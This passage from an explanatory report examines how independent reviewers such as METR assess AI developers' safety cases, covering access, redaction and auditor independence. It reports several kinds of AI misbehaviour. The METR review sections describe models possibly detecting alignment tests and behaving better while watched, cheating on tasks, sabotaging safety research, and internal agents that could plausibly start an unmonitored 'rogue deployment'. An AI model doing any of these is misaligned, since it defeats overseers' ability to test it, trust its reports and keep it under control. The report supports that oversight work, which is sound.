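The cuts were fairly small and covered details of how Anthropic filtered data and trained models, how its models differed between generations, and the state of its internal research. The company marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers knew that the rest of the text was intact. METR agreed that publishing the missing details could help competitors or people seeking to misuse the models, and would add little to transparency.

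The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment were the figures Anthropic used to rule out a dramatic jump in ability from one model to the next. METR thought the figures should stay private but recommended that Anthropic summarise them. The final report stated that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, and added some detail about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

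#### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but raised three significant objections, none serious enough to change that conclusion. First, a model might pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, without spelling it out in its reasoning. Second, Opus 4 might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behave better during them, and METR thought the company was too confident that this had not happened. Third, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or training data. If the company took few precautions, an existing model might be capable of that sabotage.

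Several smaller criticisms were about evidence that did not support the claim it was meant to support. For example, Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) as a sign of limited ability. METR thought this was barely evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 review of March 2026

The next review took about three weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic again shared the unredacted report and a draft of its internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions.

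The public version had five redactions. METR applied the same four tests and thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would harm Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. METR also corrected some of the labels. One passage labeled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Another, labeled as public safety, also concerned the company's operational security.

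Besides the redacted passages, Anthropic sent METR non-public information that had never been in the report. METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave each piece out. Some of this information changed the review. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training environments for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR at first had a significant objection to how the report presented this scan, but downgraded it to a minor one after learning, among other things, that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the environments and that people had done a basic check of those.

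In another case, METR dropped an objection because Anthropic privately explained why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. The review does not give the explanation, so readers have to trust METR's judgment that it was good.

Private evidence did not always favour the company. Anthropic disclosed that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less concerned about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

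METR again agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It had two major objections to the argument:

- **The alignment tests might not have been sensitive enough.** Many used artificial scenarios that the model could have recognised, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often it did so or how this affected its behaviour. The model had also misbehaved outside those tests. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not used identical methods to look for cheating.
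- **There was little evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities.** Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Originally, three had thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them, and METR could not tell how much pressure they had felt.

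METR learned of the five changed answers from Anthropic's public system card, the document that describes a model and its test results. Any careful reader could have found them there. The private material was more useful for settling questions, such as what had happened to the training environments that the scan missed.

METR also said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Someone reviewing a safety case before release would not have that reassurance and would have to rely much more on the two bodies of evidence METR found weak.

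### The review of automated research, May 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also considered whether a model might cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. It rated this risk as very low for Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models. METR reviewed this assessment using further non-public material, along with some from the previous review. It accepted the conclusion but judged that the evidence in the report was not enough to establish it.

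Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and its own earlier research had found that people give badly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no", the kind of error a reviewer can find in the raw results but not in a summary. A larger gap was that the argument concentrated on full automation, although AI that greatly sped up AI research without fully automating it could also be dangerous.

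METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. A board that read only the shared conclusion of "very low" risk would not know that the company's argument had failed and that the reviewer had reached the same conclusion from other evidence.

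### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report, an assessment that did not start from any developer's argument. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to specific non-public information, such as how the companies used those models themselves. METR studied the models' capabilities and alignment and the companies' monitoring. The project also included private reports specific to each company, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

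A "rogue deployment" is a group of AI agents that keeps running on its own without any person knowing about it. METR concluded that the agents in use inside these companies could plausibly have started a small one, and plausibly had a motive to do so. This does not mean that a rogue deployment had happened or was likely. The finding matters for reviewing safety cases because it concerns models in internal use, so a reviewer with access only to released products could not have tested it.

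An assessment like this can cover dangers that no company has written a safety case about, but it cannot replace a review of a developer's argument, because it does not establish whether the developer's reasons for going ahead are sound. A company could receive a reassuring assessment and still be relying on a flawed argument, as Anthropic was in its section on automated research.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers produce and share more evidence of this kind, including records of incidents involving their own agents. It also suggests examining whether training may have suppressed signs of worse misalignment, a concern that also came up in the pilot review.

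### More access, more redaction

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the company's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

The second involved much more. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". METR was already studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks on the work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data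 on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind for AAL-2, though it covered only one question.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

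The private version of the risk report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one, helps to explain the disagreement. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out the possibility that the true figure was above 2, which was the uncertainty that mattered most to anyone watching a threshold.

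METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In response, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

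Anthropic's control over what METR published also varied from one review to the next:

| Review | What Anthropic could do to METR's text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Check it before publication under a confidentiality agreement | Nothing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redact it, or veto publication | METR reworded one minor point |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Redact it, or veto publication | No redactions; minor edits after Anthropic's comments |
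| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The heavy redactions in November may have had more to do with the subject than with the company's attitude, since data on computing power and research speed are what a rival would want. But the pattern will probably recur, because a reviewer who sees more secrets has more material that the company will not let it publish.

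A veto, unlike a redaction, lets a company suppress the whole review. Anthropic does not appear to have used its veto, but a reviewer who knows about it may write more gently. METR said in March that it wanted future publication checks to cover redactions only.

### How companies protect what they share

Most access so far depends on contracts. Brundage and colleagues want each contract to specify what auditors may examine, how they may use and store it, and when the company may widen, restrict or withdraw access. They also want it to make auditors liable for leaks and provide quick access to independent mediation, so that a dispute over one document doesn't stall the audit. These terms matter for the auditors due to start under the White House accord, because the accord gives them no stated right to see anything.

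Confidentiality agreements provide penalties after a leak, so companies add practical controls to prevent one. They can lend auditors monitored laptops or have them work on the premises. Brundage and colleagues also point to company mergers, in which a "clean team" reads a rival's secrets in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. Another option is to divide the audit so that the person who inspects the training data never sees the security plans.

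Software may eventually reduce the need to share secrets. An auditor's test could run on a company's model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with a tool from OpenMined, but only on small systems not in real use. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise documents that are too sensitive to share, but this would be a weak substitute when the reviewer doubts the reliability of AI systems.

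Reviewers also need to control what their own staff see and disclose. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, the lowest being public and the highest restricted to a small group. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers who evaluate it may see its output. METR runs background checks on new employees and trains them with mock questioning. Its list of easy mistakes includes leaving a revealing title in a shared calendar, using inside knowledge to bet on a public prediction market, and confirming that one does *not* have access to a model, which helps people infer which models one can access.

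METR tells staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information, and to avoid sweeping comparisons between companies except in official communications. This rule is reasonable, because a casual remark could reveal a secret, but it means that almost everything the public learns from METR's access must come through documents that the company may have had the right to edit.

Auditors may also need legal protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", rules that shield auditors from legal action for good-faith work if they follow established practice. They also want protected channels for employees to report omissions.

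All of these arrangements depend on the company's consent, except where the law gives someone power to compel access. Of the laws and pledges described earlier, only the EU's AI Act clearly gives that power for frontier safety evidence, so an expert appointed by the European Commission would have a stronger position than any reviewer METR has sent to Anthropic.

### The case for limits, and the replies

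One of developers' main reasons to restrict access is commercial. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it cannot publish, and a reviewer who works for several developers could unintentionally carry secrets between them. Another reason is that some details are dangerous in themselves. For example, a full account of how a safety filter fails would help people bypass it.

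The third is security, because every outside body that holds a company's secrets is another place they can be stolen from. METR (2026) reported two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used it to run up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by accident. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

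Privacy law can also restrict who sees training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information, as Brundage and colleagues note.

These are better reasons to keep details from the public than from a reviewer. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they pay to break into their systems. The near-misses at METR are a reason to set strict conditions on how a reviewer stores material, or to require the reviewer to read it on the company's premises.

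Private access may not be enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because the science of loss-of-control risk is so young. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor can confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgements.

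METR's experience in November supports this. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. People who rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts benefit from long-established rules about what counts as profit, but readers of METR's assessment had no such rules. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but the redactions prevented them from trying. Secrecy therefore does more harm in a young field than in an established one.

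Anthropic describes a middle course in which evaluators see confidential information and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Whether this works depends on how much evidence remains after redaction. Companies could often publish a range instead of a figure, or publish the figure later, once newer models have made it less useful to competitors. In the pilot review, Anthropic did a modest version of this when it described a confidential estimate without giving the number.

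### When a company refuses

When a company shows evidence to a reviewer but not to the public, readers have to rely on the reviewer's judgement. If it refuses to show the reviewer either, nobody outside the company has checked the evidence, and the reviewer's conclusion has to reflect that.

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. Under ISA 705, an international financial auditing standard they cite, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, but does not have to assume that the accounts are false. This is a sensible model for safety cases too, because the developer already has the burden of proof, and a claim without evidence fails whatever the company's reason for withholding the evidence.

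Suppose the company with the coding model refuses to show a reviewer the 200 planted changes because they would be a guide for saboteurs. The reviewer could respond in stages:

1. Offer a safer way to see them. One vetted member of the team could read them at the company's office and take no copies.
2. If the company still refuses, look for a substitute. The reviewer could write new harmful changes and ask to repeat the exercise with those.
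3. If that is impossible, treat the sub-claim that code reviewers catch harmful changes as unsupported, and work out what depends on it. Here the top-level claim does, so the reviewer cannot endorse the safety case.
4. Report what the reviewer asked for, what the company refused, the reason it gave, and how the refusal affected the conclusion.

If a company has a good reason for withholding evidence, such as a privacy law, the reviewer may describe its conduct differently, but the evidence is still missing. If the missing evidence concerns only part of the claim, the reviewer can narrow the conclusion, for instance by endorsing the claim for changes to the company's website but not for changes to its training system.

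A reviewer can report that a company refused to show it evidence only if the contract allows it. In November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Reviewers should secure that right before they start, and extend it to evidence the company withholds from them. If a company will not agree to this, it could keep its refusals secret, and a reviewer has good reason to decline the work.

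## How reviewers are kept independent

A reviewer who has seen all the evidence may still soften the findings to keep the client. The White House accord doesn't define "independent", so each company can decide what it means. Accountants have detailed rules on independence, many adopted after scandals. These rules are a good place to start, but they don't fit AI exactly. METR, for instance, takes no money from the companies it reviews, but it can't do the work unless they give it access.

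### Five threats to a reviewer's judgement

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants sorts threats to an accountant's judgement into five categories in the current edition of its international code of ethics (IESBA, 2025). All five could affect a reviewer at the company with the coding model.

| Threat | What it means | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest improperly influences the reviewer | The reviewer wants next year's contract, or owns shares in the company |
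| Self-review | The reviewer relies on earlier work by the same person or firm without properly evaluating it | The reviewer designed the exercise with 200 planted changes and must now say whether they were subtle enough |
| Advocacy | The reviewer promotes the client's position so far that objectivity suffers | The reviewer has told legislators that the company's safeguards are the best in the industry |
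| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the reviewer too sympathetic or too accepting | The lead reviewer used to work with the people who wrote the safety case |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the reviewer from acting objectively | The company hints that a harsh review would end access to its internal models |

One fact about a reviewer can threaten their independence in several ways. For example, a former employee of the company may have friends there and also own its shares. Working for a separate employer does not guarantee detachment either. The independent adviser for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft endorsed a flawed safety case.

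IESBA distinguishes independence of mind, the ability to reach a conclusion without improper influence, from independence in appearance. A reviewer lacks independence in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the circumstances had compromised the reviewer's objectivity. Appearance matters a great deal for frontier AI because when a company redacts most of the evidence, readers cannot check the reviewer's reasoning and have to decide whether to trust the reviewer.

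If a threat is too serious, the code gives accountants three options: remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it to an acceptable level, or turn down the work.

### How current reviewers are funded

METR relies on donations from foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, among others. It reports that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. In the earlier *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder was open to gifts from individual employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. METR is not currently short of money, as its *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026.

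The ties that remain are mostly not financial. Developers give METR large amounts of free use of their models, for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. They also control its access to confidential information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses models in use inside four companies, is unusually frank about the effects of these ties. METR needed good working relationships with the companies, so it let any of them leave the project silently at any point before approving the use of their information, and it was slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

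METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak, marginal criticism is normal editing. But its account shows how an intimidation threat to independence can arise even when nobody threatens the reviewer. METR has also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in at least four reviews, while criticising the arguments for it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether METR agreed because the risk really was low or because it was slightly deferential.

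METR also has an intellectual stake. In 2023 it helped develop and promote the idea of responsible scaling policies, under which a developer strengthens its safeguards as its models become more capable. It now reviews reports that Anthropic writes under such a policy, which creates a mild self-review threat, though METR's criticisms of those reports suggest that it has not been inhibited much. METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office, which supervises the same companies.

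The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage co-founded in 2025, is a think tank that promotes auditing. It plans pilot audits but does not intend to become a regular auditor. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists among its funders foundations, an insurer called the AI Underwriting Company, and several current non-executive employees and former staff of frontier developers. METR's rule would exclude the current employees as donors. No donor provides most of AVERI's money, and five AI companies have offered it free use of their models. Brundage used to work at OpenAI, and an AI insurer stands to gain if audits become common. Disclosing these ties lets readers take them into account but doesn't remove them.

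Commercial assessors such as Schellman and Accenture earn their income from clients, so the self-interest threat is more direct. Accenture is so large that it hardly needs fees from safety evaluations, but its joint business with Anthropic gives it another reason to keep Anthropic happy.

### Who chooses and who pays: the Gujarat experiment

Companies normally choose and pay their auditors. The best experimental evidence on whether this matters comes from a two-year study that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

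Gujarat required certain factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visited the plant, measured pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater, and sent a report to the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked being replaced by a more lenient one.

The researchers took 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under a new system, which made several changes together:

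- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for careful measurements.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. The researchers also measured pollution at these factories, so they could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions.

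Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same period, and they reported more truthfully when the factory was not paying them. This suggests that the old system led competent auditors to file false reports.

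The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average across pollutants. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

Because the changes came as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Central payment alone might have achieved much less.

#### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers would pay into a fund, and a body they did not control would pay the reviewers. The cost is modest. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a company-wide audit would cost $1 million or more, so auditing each of the six accord signatories once a year would cost at least $6 million in total.

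Random assignment is harder because there are few reviewers. If only three teams could assess a claim about biological weapons and one had a conflict of interest, the draw would be between two, and the company could cultivate good relations with both. A draw would still prevent the company from dropping a reviewer who had been harsh the year before.

Back-checking suits test results, because a second team could repeat a sample of the sabotage exercise and compare the miss rates, much as the technical staff in Gujarat repeated measurements. But nobody can measure whether an argument is sound. Two teams could review the same safety case separately, and wide disagreement would show that at least one was unreliable, but not which. Another possible test is to insert known errors into a practice safety case and count how many each reviewer finds. Paying reviewers for accuracy would be the riskiest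 feature to copy, because without a known correct answer to compare against, they would earn more by agreeing with each other.

Gujarat's factories also faced a regulator that could shut them down. The accord carries no penalty, so more truthful reviews might not change companies' behaviour as much.

Brundage and colleagues think a ban on paying for favourable results is necessary but not enough, because a reviewer may still believe that future work depends on pleasing the client. In January 2026 they called for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of the year. The accord's signatories are due to hire auditors by the same date and will apparently choose and pay the auditors themselves.

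### When the reviewer also sells advice

The standard example of a consulting conflict is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts and overstated profits, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen collapsed the following year after its staff destroyed documents about the audit.

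An auditor who earns more from advising a client than from auditing it can lose both incomes by challenging the client. The auditor may also have to judge systems or transactions that colleagues helped design. To address these conflicts of interest, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred American audit firms from selling several services to the public companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems.

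Reviewing a safety case most resembles assurance work other than financial audits, and IESBA's rules for that work are less absolute. IESBA warns of a self-review threat if a firm designs, operates or monitors a client's IT controls and later gives assurance about them. The firm may be able to reduce the threat by using different staff or having an uninvolved person check the work. If it can't, it must give up either the IT work or the assurance work. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between auditing and consulting.

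For AI, the stricter rule seems right for any control that the top-level claim depends on. If a firm built the monitoring system meant to catch sabotage by the coding model, a separate team from the same firm would still have to tell a paying client that its colleagues' product had failed. A contract to redesign the company's payroll software would create no self-review threat, but a large contract could still create a self-interest threat.

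### Limits on dependence on one client

Accountants also limit how much of a firm's income may come from a single client. IESBA's rule for auditing the accounts of "public interest entities", a category that includes listed companies, has several stages:

1. If a client supplies more than 15 per cent of the firm's total fees for two consecutive years, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before it issues its opinion. If such a review could reduce the threat to an acceptable level, the firm must arrange it.
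2. The firm must tell the client's board or equivalent body about the dependence. It must also make sure that the public can learn of it after the second year.
3. If the situation lasts for five consecutive years, the firm must resign once it has issued its fifth opinion.

The firm can stay longer if there is a compelling public interest, such as a lack of viable alternatives. A regulator or professional body must agree, and an outside accountant must review each later audit before the firm issues its opinion. For other audit clients, the threshold is 30 per cent over five years, and the consequences are milder.

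None of this binds reviewers of AI safety cases. If the 15 per cent limit did apply to them, a reviewer whose only income was equal fees from the six accord signatories would receive 16.7 per cent from each and exceed the limit for all six. To comply, it would have to earn at least 10 per cent of its income elsewhere. Competition between specialist reviewers would make the limit harder to meet. If three reviewers each served two signatories, each reviewer would have to earn at least 70 per cent of its income elsewhere.

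Brundage and colleagues note that accountants have used benchmarks of 10 or 15 per cent for the share of a firm's income that comes from one client. They suggest that frontier AI may need a higher benchmark because there are so few developers. A higher benchmark is probably realistic for the first few years, provided that an outsider checks the work whenever a reviewer exceeds the ordinary limit.

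A limit based on a firm's total fees misses other kinds of dependence. The $52 million that Enron paid Andersen was well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered enormously to the Houston office that handled the account. IESBA now treats heavy dependence by a single partner or office as a separate threat to independence. METR depends on developers for access, but it would pass any fee test because they pay it nothing. Disclosures should therefore cover free computing, access and joint business as well as fees.

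IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* warns that a fee can also be too low for a firm to do the work properly. It lists whether a regulator or other independent body sets the fee as one factor that affects this threat. The central fund in Gujarat dealt with the same problem by fixing the fee in advance.

### Shares, job offers and long relationships

Some of the hardest conflicts of interest involve individual reviewers. Many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies they would review. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the audited company, while other team members may hold shares if they disclose them. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly, and almost anyone with a pension may own a little of a listed AI company through an index fund. A sensible rule would focus on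 holdings large enough to matter to the reviewer.

A reviewer's shares in a competitor also matter, although the proposed ban doesn't cover them. A reviewer with a large stake in one developer could gain from a damaging report about another. This bias would make the review harsher, and the reviewed company would have good reason to object.

Cooling-off periods require people to wait before moving between a company and its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions. A recent employee may go easy on former colleagues, and a reviewer who hopes to work for the company may avoid offending a future employer. IESBA requires firms to have assurance team members report when they begin job negotiations with a client, and suggests taking them off the engagement. The same rule would place little burden on AI reviewers and would address a serious temptation, since the companies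 under review are among the most attractive employers in the field.

Rotation is meant to keep reviewers from growing too close to the developer. For assurance work outside financial auditing, IESBA sets no fixed term. The firm judges whether someone has been involved for too long and, if so, how long they must stay away. Rotation also loses some of the knowledge that reviewers build up from one safety review to the next. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic, for example, drew on confidential information from the one in March. Replacing the lead reviewer every few years while keeping some of the team would preserve much of that knowledge and still bring in someone with fewer ties to the developer.

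### The right to publish and protection from dismissal

A reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish cannot credibly promise to report bad news. METR has gained more freedom to publish since its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that those tests were not audits, partly because a confidentiality agreement left METR with no right or responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies. For the Frontier Risk Report, companies decided which of their secrets METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the report.

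The May 2026 review fell between these arrangements. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could veto publication but allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This is a useful protection because journalists and customers would have noticed if the review never appeared. The silent exit in the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, would have let a company withdraw after seeing unfavourable results without the public knowing that it had taken part.

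A company can also suppress a finding by dismissing the reviewer. In the European Union, a company may dismiss its financial auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include a disagreement about accounting treatment. American listed companies must disclose a change of auditor and any significant recent disagreements with the old one. A contract for an AI review could copy both rules. It could also give the power to hire and dismiss the reviewer to the independent board committee that the accord already requires, rather than to the managers who wrote the safety case.

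Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms for access, independence and reporting. If every reviewer insisted on the same terms, a company would gain less by looking for a pliable one. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has written an initial standard, AEF-1, which prohibits payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage, whose colleagues at AVERI helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard".

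### A worked example

Suppose the company with the coding model wants to pay a specialist firm $1 million to review its safety case, and the firm's total income this year will be $4 million. Last year the firm earned a similar share of its income from the company by designing the exercise with 200 planted changes. The firm's proposed lead reviewer left the company eight months ago and still owns shares in it. The draft contract lets the company cancel with 30 days' notice and veto publication.

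| Problem | Main threats | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company supplies 25 per cent of the firm's income, above 15 per cent for a second year | Self-interest, intimidation | An outside expert reviews the work before publication; the firm finds more clients | The firm still needs the company's goodwill for now |
| The firm designed the sabotage exercise | Self-review | A different organisation assesses the exercise and publishes its findings separately | The firm may resist criticism of its design |
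| The lead reviewer is a recent employee with shares | Self-interest, familiarity | Someone else leads; the former employee only answers specific technical questions | The former employee's answers may still favour old colleagues |
| The company can cancel the contract or veto the report | Intimidation | The board committee controls dismissal and must publish its reasons; the company may redact secrets but not veto the report | The company can refuse access next year |

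The firm would need a total income of about $6.7 million to bring the company's share down to 15 per cent without cutting the fee, so it would have to nearly double what it earns from others. It could not do that before the review begins, so the outside expert is essential.

If the company refuses to let another organisation assess the exercise, the firm should decline the job. The safety case depends on whether the code reviewers would catch realistic sabotage, and the firm cannot credibly judge that from an exercise it designed itself. The other problems are serious but manageable, but the remedies require an outside expert, a second organisation and a new lead reviewer, all qualified and free of similar conflicts.

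### Who checks the reviewers?

Readers also need some assurance that reviewers are competent and follow such rules. One option is accreditation, in which a recognised body tests reviewers before they can work and can later withdraw its approval. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so a team might qualify to assess information security but not biological risk. But nobody yet knows which qualifications predict a good safety review. The experts who would set the requirements are also largely the people who would need to meet them, so they might favour their own methods or keep out newcomers.

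Inspection examines a reviewer's actual work, whereas accreditation shows only that the reviewer was once qualified. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee firms that audit American public companies. The board sets standards, inspects completed audits, and can fine auditors or bar them from auditing these companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In 46 per cent of the audits examined in its 2023 inspections, inspectors found that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But new firms assessing AI could easily do worse, because they lack the experience and detailed standards that these auditors had.

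Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards, which would give it public legitimacy. Brundage hopes such a body could pay more than the government does and so attract technical staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, until one exists, companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent assessments of audit quality and publish the results. Inspectors would need to see the reviewer's confidential working papers, so developers would have to agree to that in advance or the law would have to require it.

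Liability gives reviewers a financial reason to be careful, because people harmed by a negligent review could sue. It works best when the harm is likely to be traceable to the reviewer and small enough for the reviewer to pay for. A small firm that wrongly endorsed a safety case could not come close to compensating the victims of a catastrophe, and insurance would cover only part of the loss. Fear of lawsuits might also lead reviewers to write vague conclusions. The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues propose would reduce this fear while leaving careless reviewers liable. Andersen's collapse shows the risk of relying on punishment after the fact, since it removed a very large auditor from the market and did nothing for the investors who had already lost their money.

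### Government reviewers or private ones?

A government reviewer doesn't need the developer's fees and can have legal powers of access. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine existing systems of auditing and oversight to determine when governments should do this work themselves. The systems covered aircraft certification, radio equipment, medical software, the accounts of public companies, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and electricity networks.

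They distinguish four kinds of auditor:

| Auditor | Independence | Resources and expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | Subject to public scrutiny | Slow to expand; builds expertise if the public cares about the risk |
| Private auditor appointed by a public body | Has to do good work to win reappointment | Specialised experts, but tendering is inflexible |
| Private auditor chosen by the company | Tempted to be lenient to win reappointment | Flexible supply of firms |
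| The company's own internal auditor | Serves private interests | Immediately available, with detailed knowledge of the product |

These types are idealized, and Stein and colleagues caution that many auditors appointed by public bodies currently have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting work.

Researchers have found that public bodies tend to take a larger role when risks are uncertain, outsiders could suffer severe harm, claims are expensive to verify and the necessary information is sensitive. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the evidence, oversee the auditors and share the work of collecting evidence with operators' internal staff. Large markets with many companies rely more on private auditors, who can expand more easily to meet demand.

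Stein and colleagues recommend that governments become directly involved in safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, especially tests that require access to a model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private firms could audit governance and security and run tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees.

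The comparison describes who audits what in each industry but, as the paper acknowledges, does not measure which arrangements work best. It assumes that a system is likely to be effective when the type of auditor suits the industry's risks and conditions. The recommendation is plausible, but the nine cases do not prove that government reviewers would catch more errors in a safety case.

Government reviewers also have conflicts of interest. A government may want its national AI companies to beat foreign competitors, may buy their products for its armed forces, or may replace officials who deliver unwelcome findings. A public body without enough expertise may also let the company do part of its own review. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in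 total.

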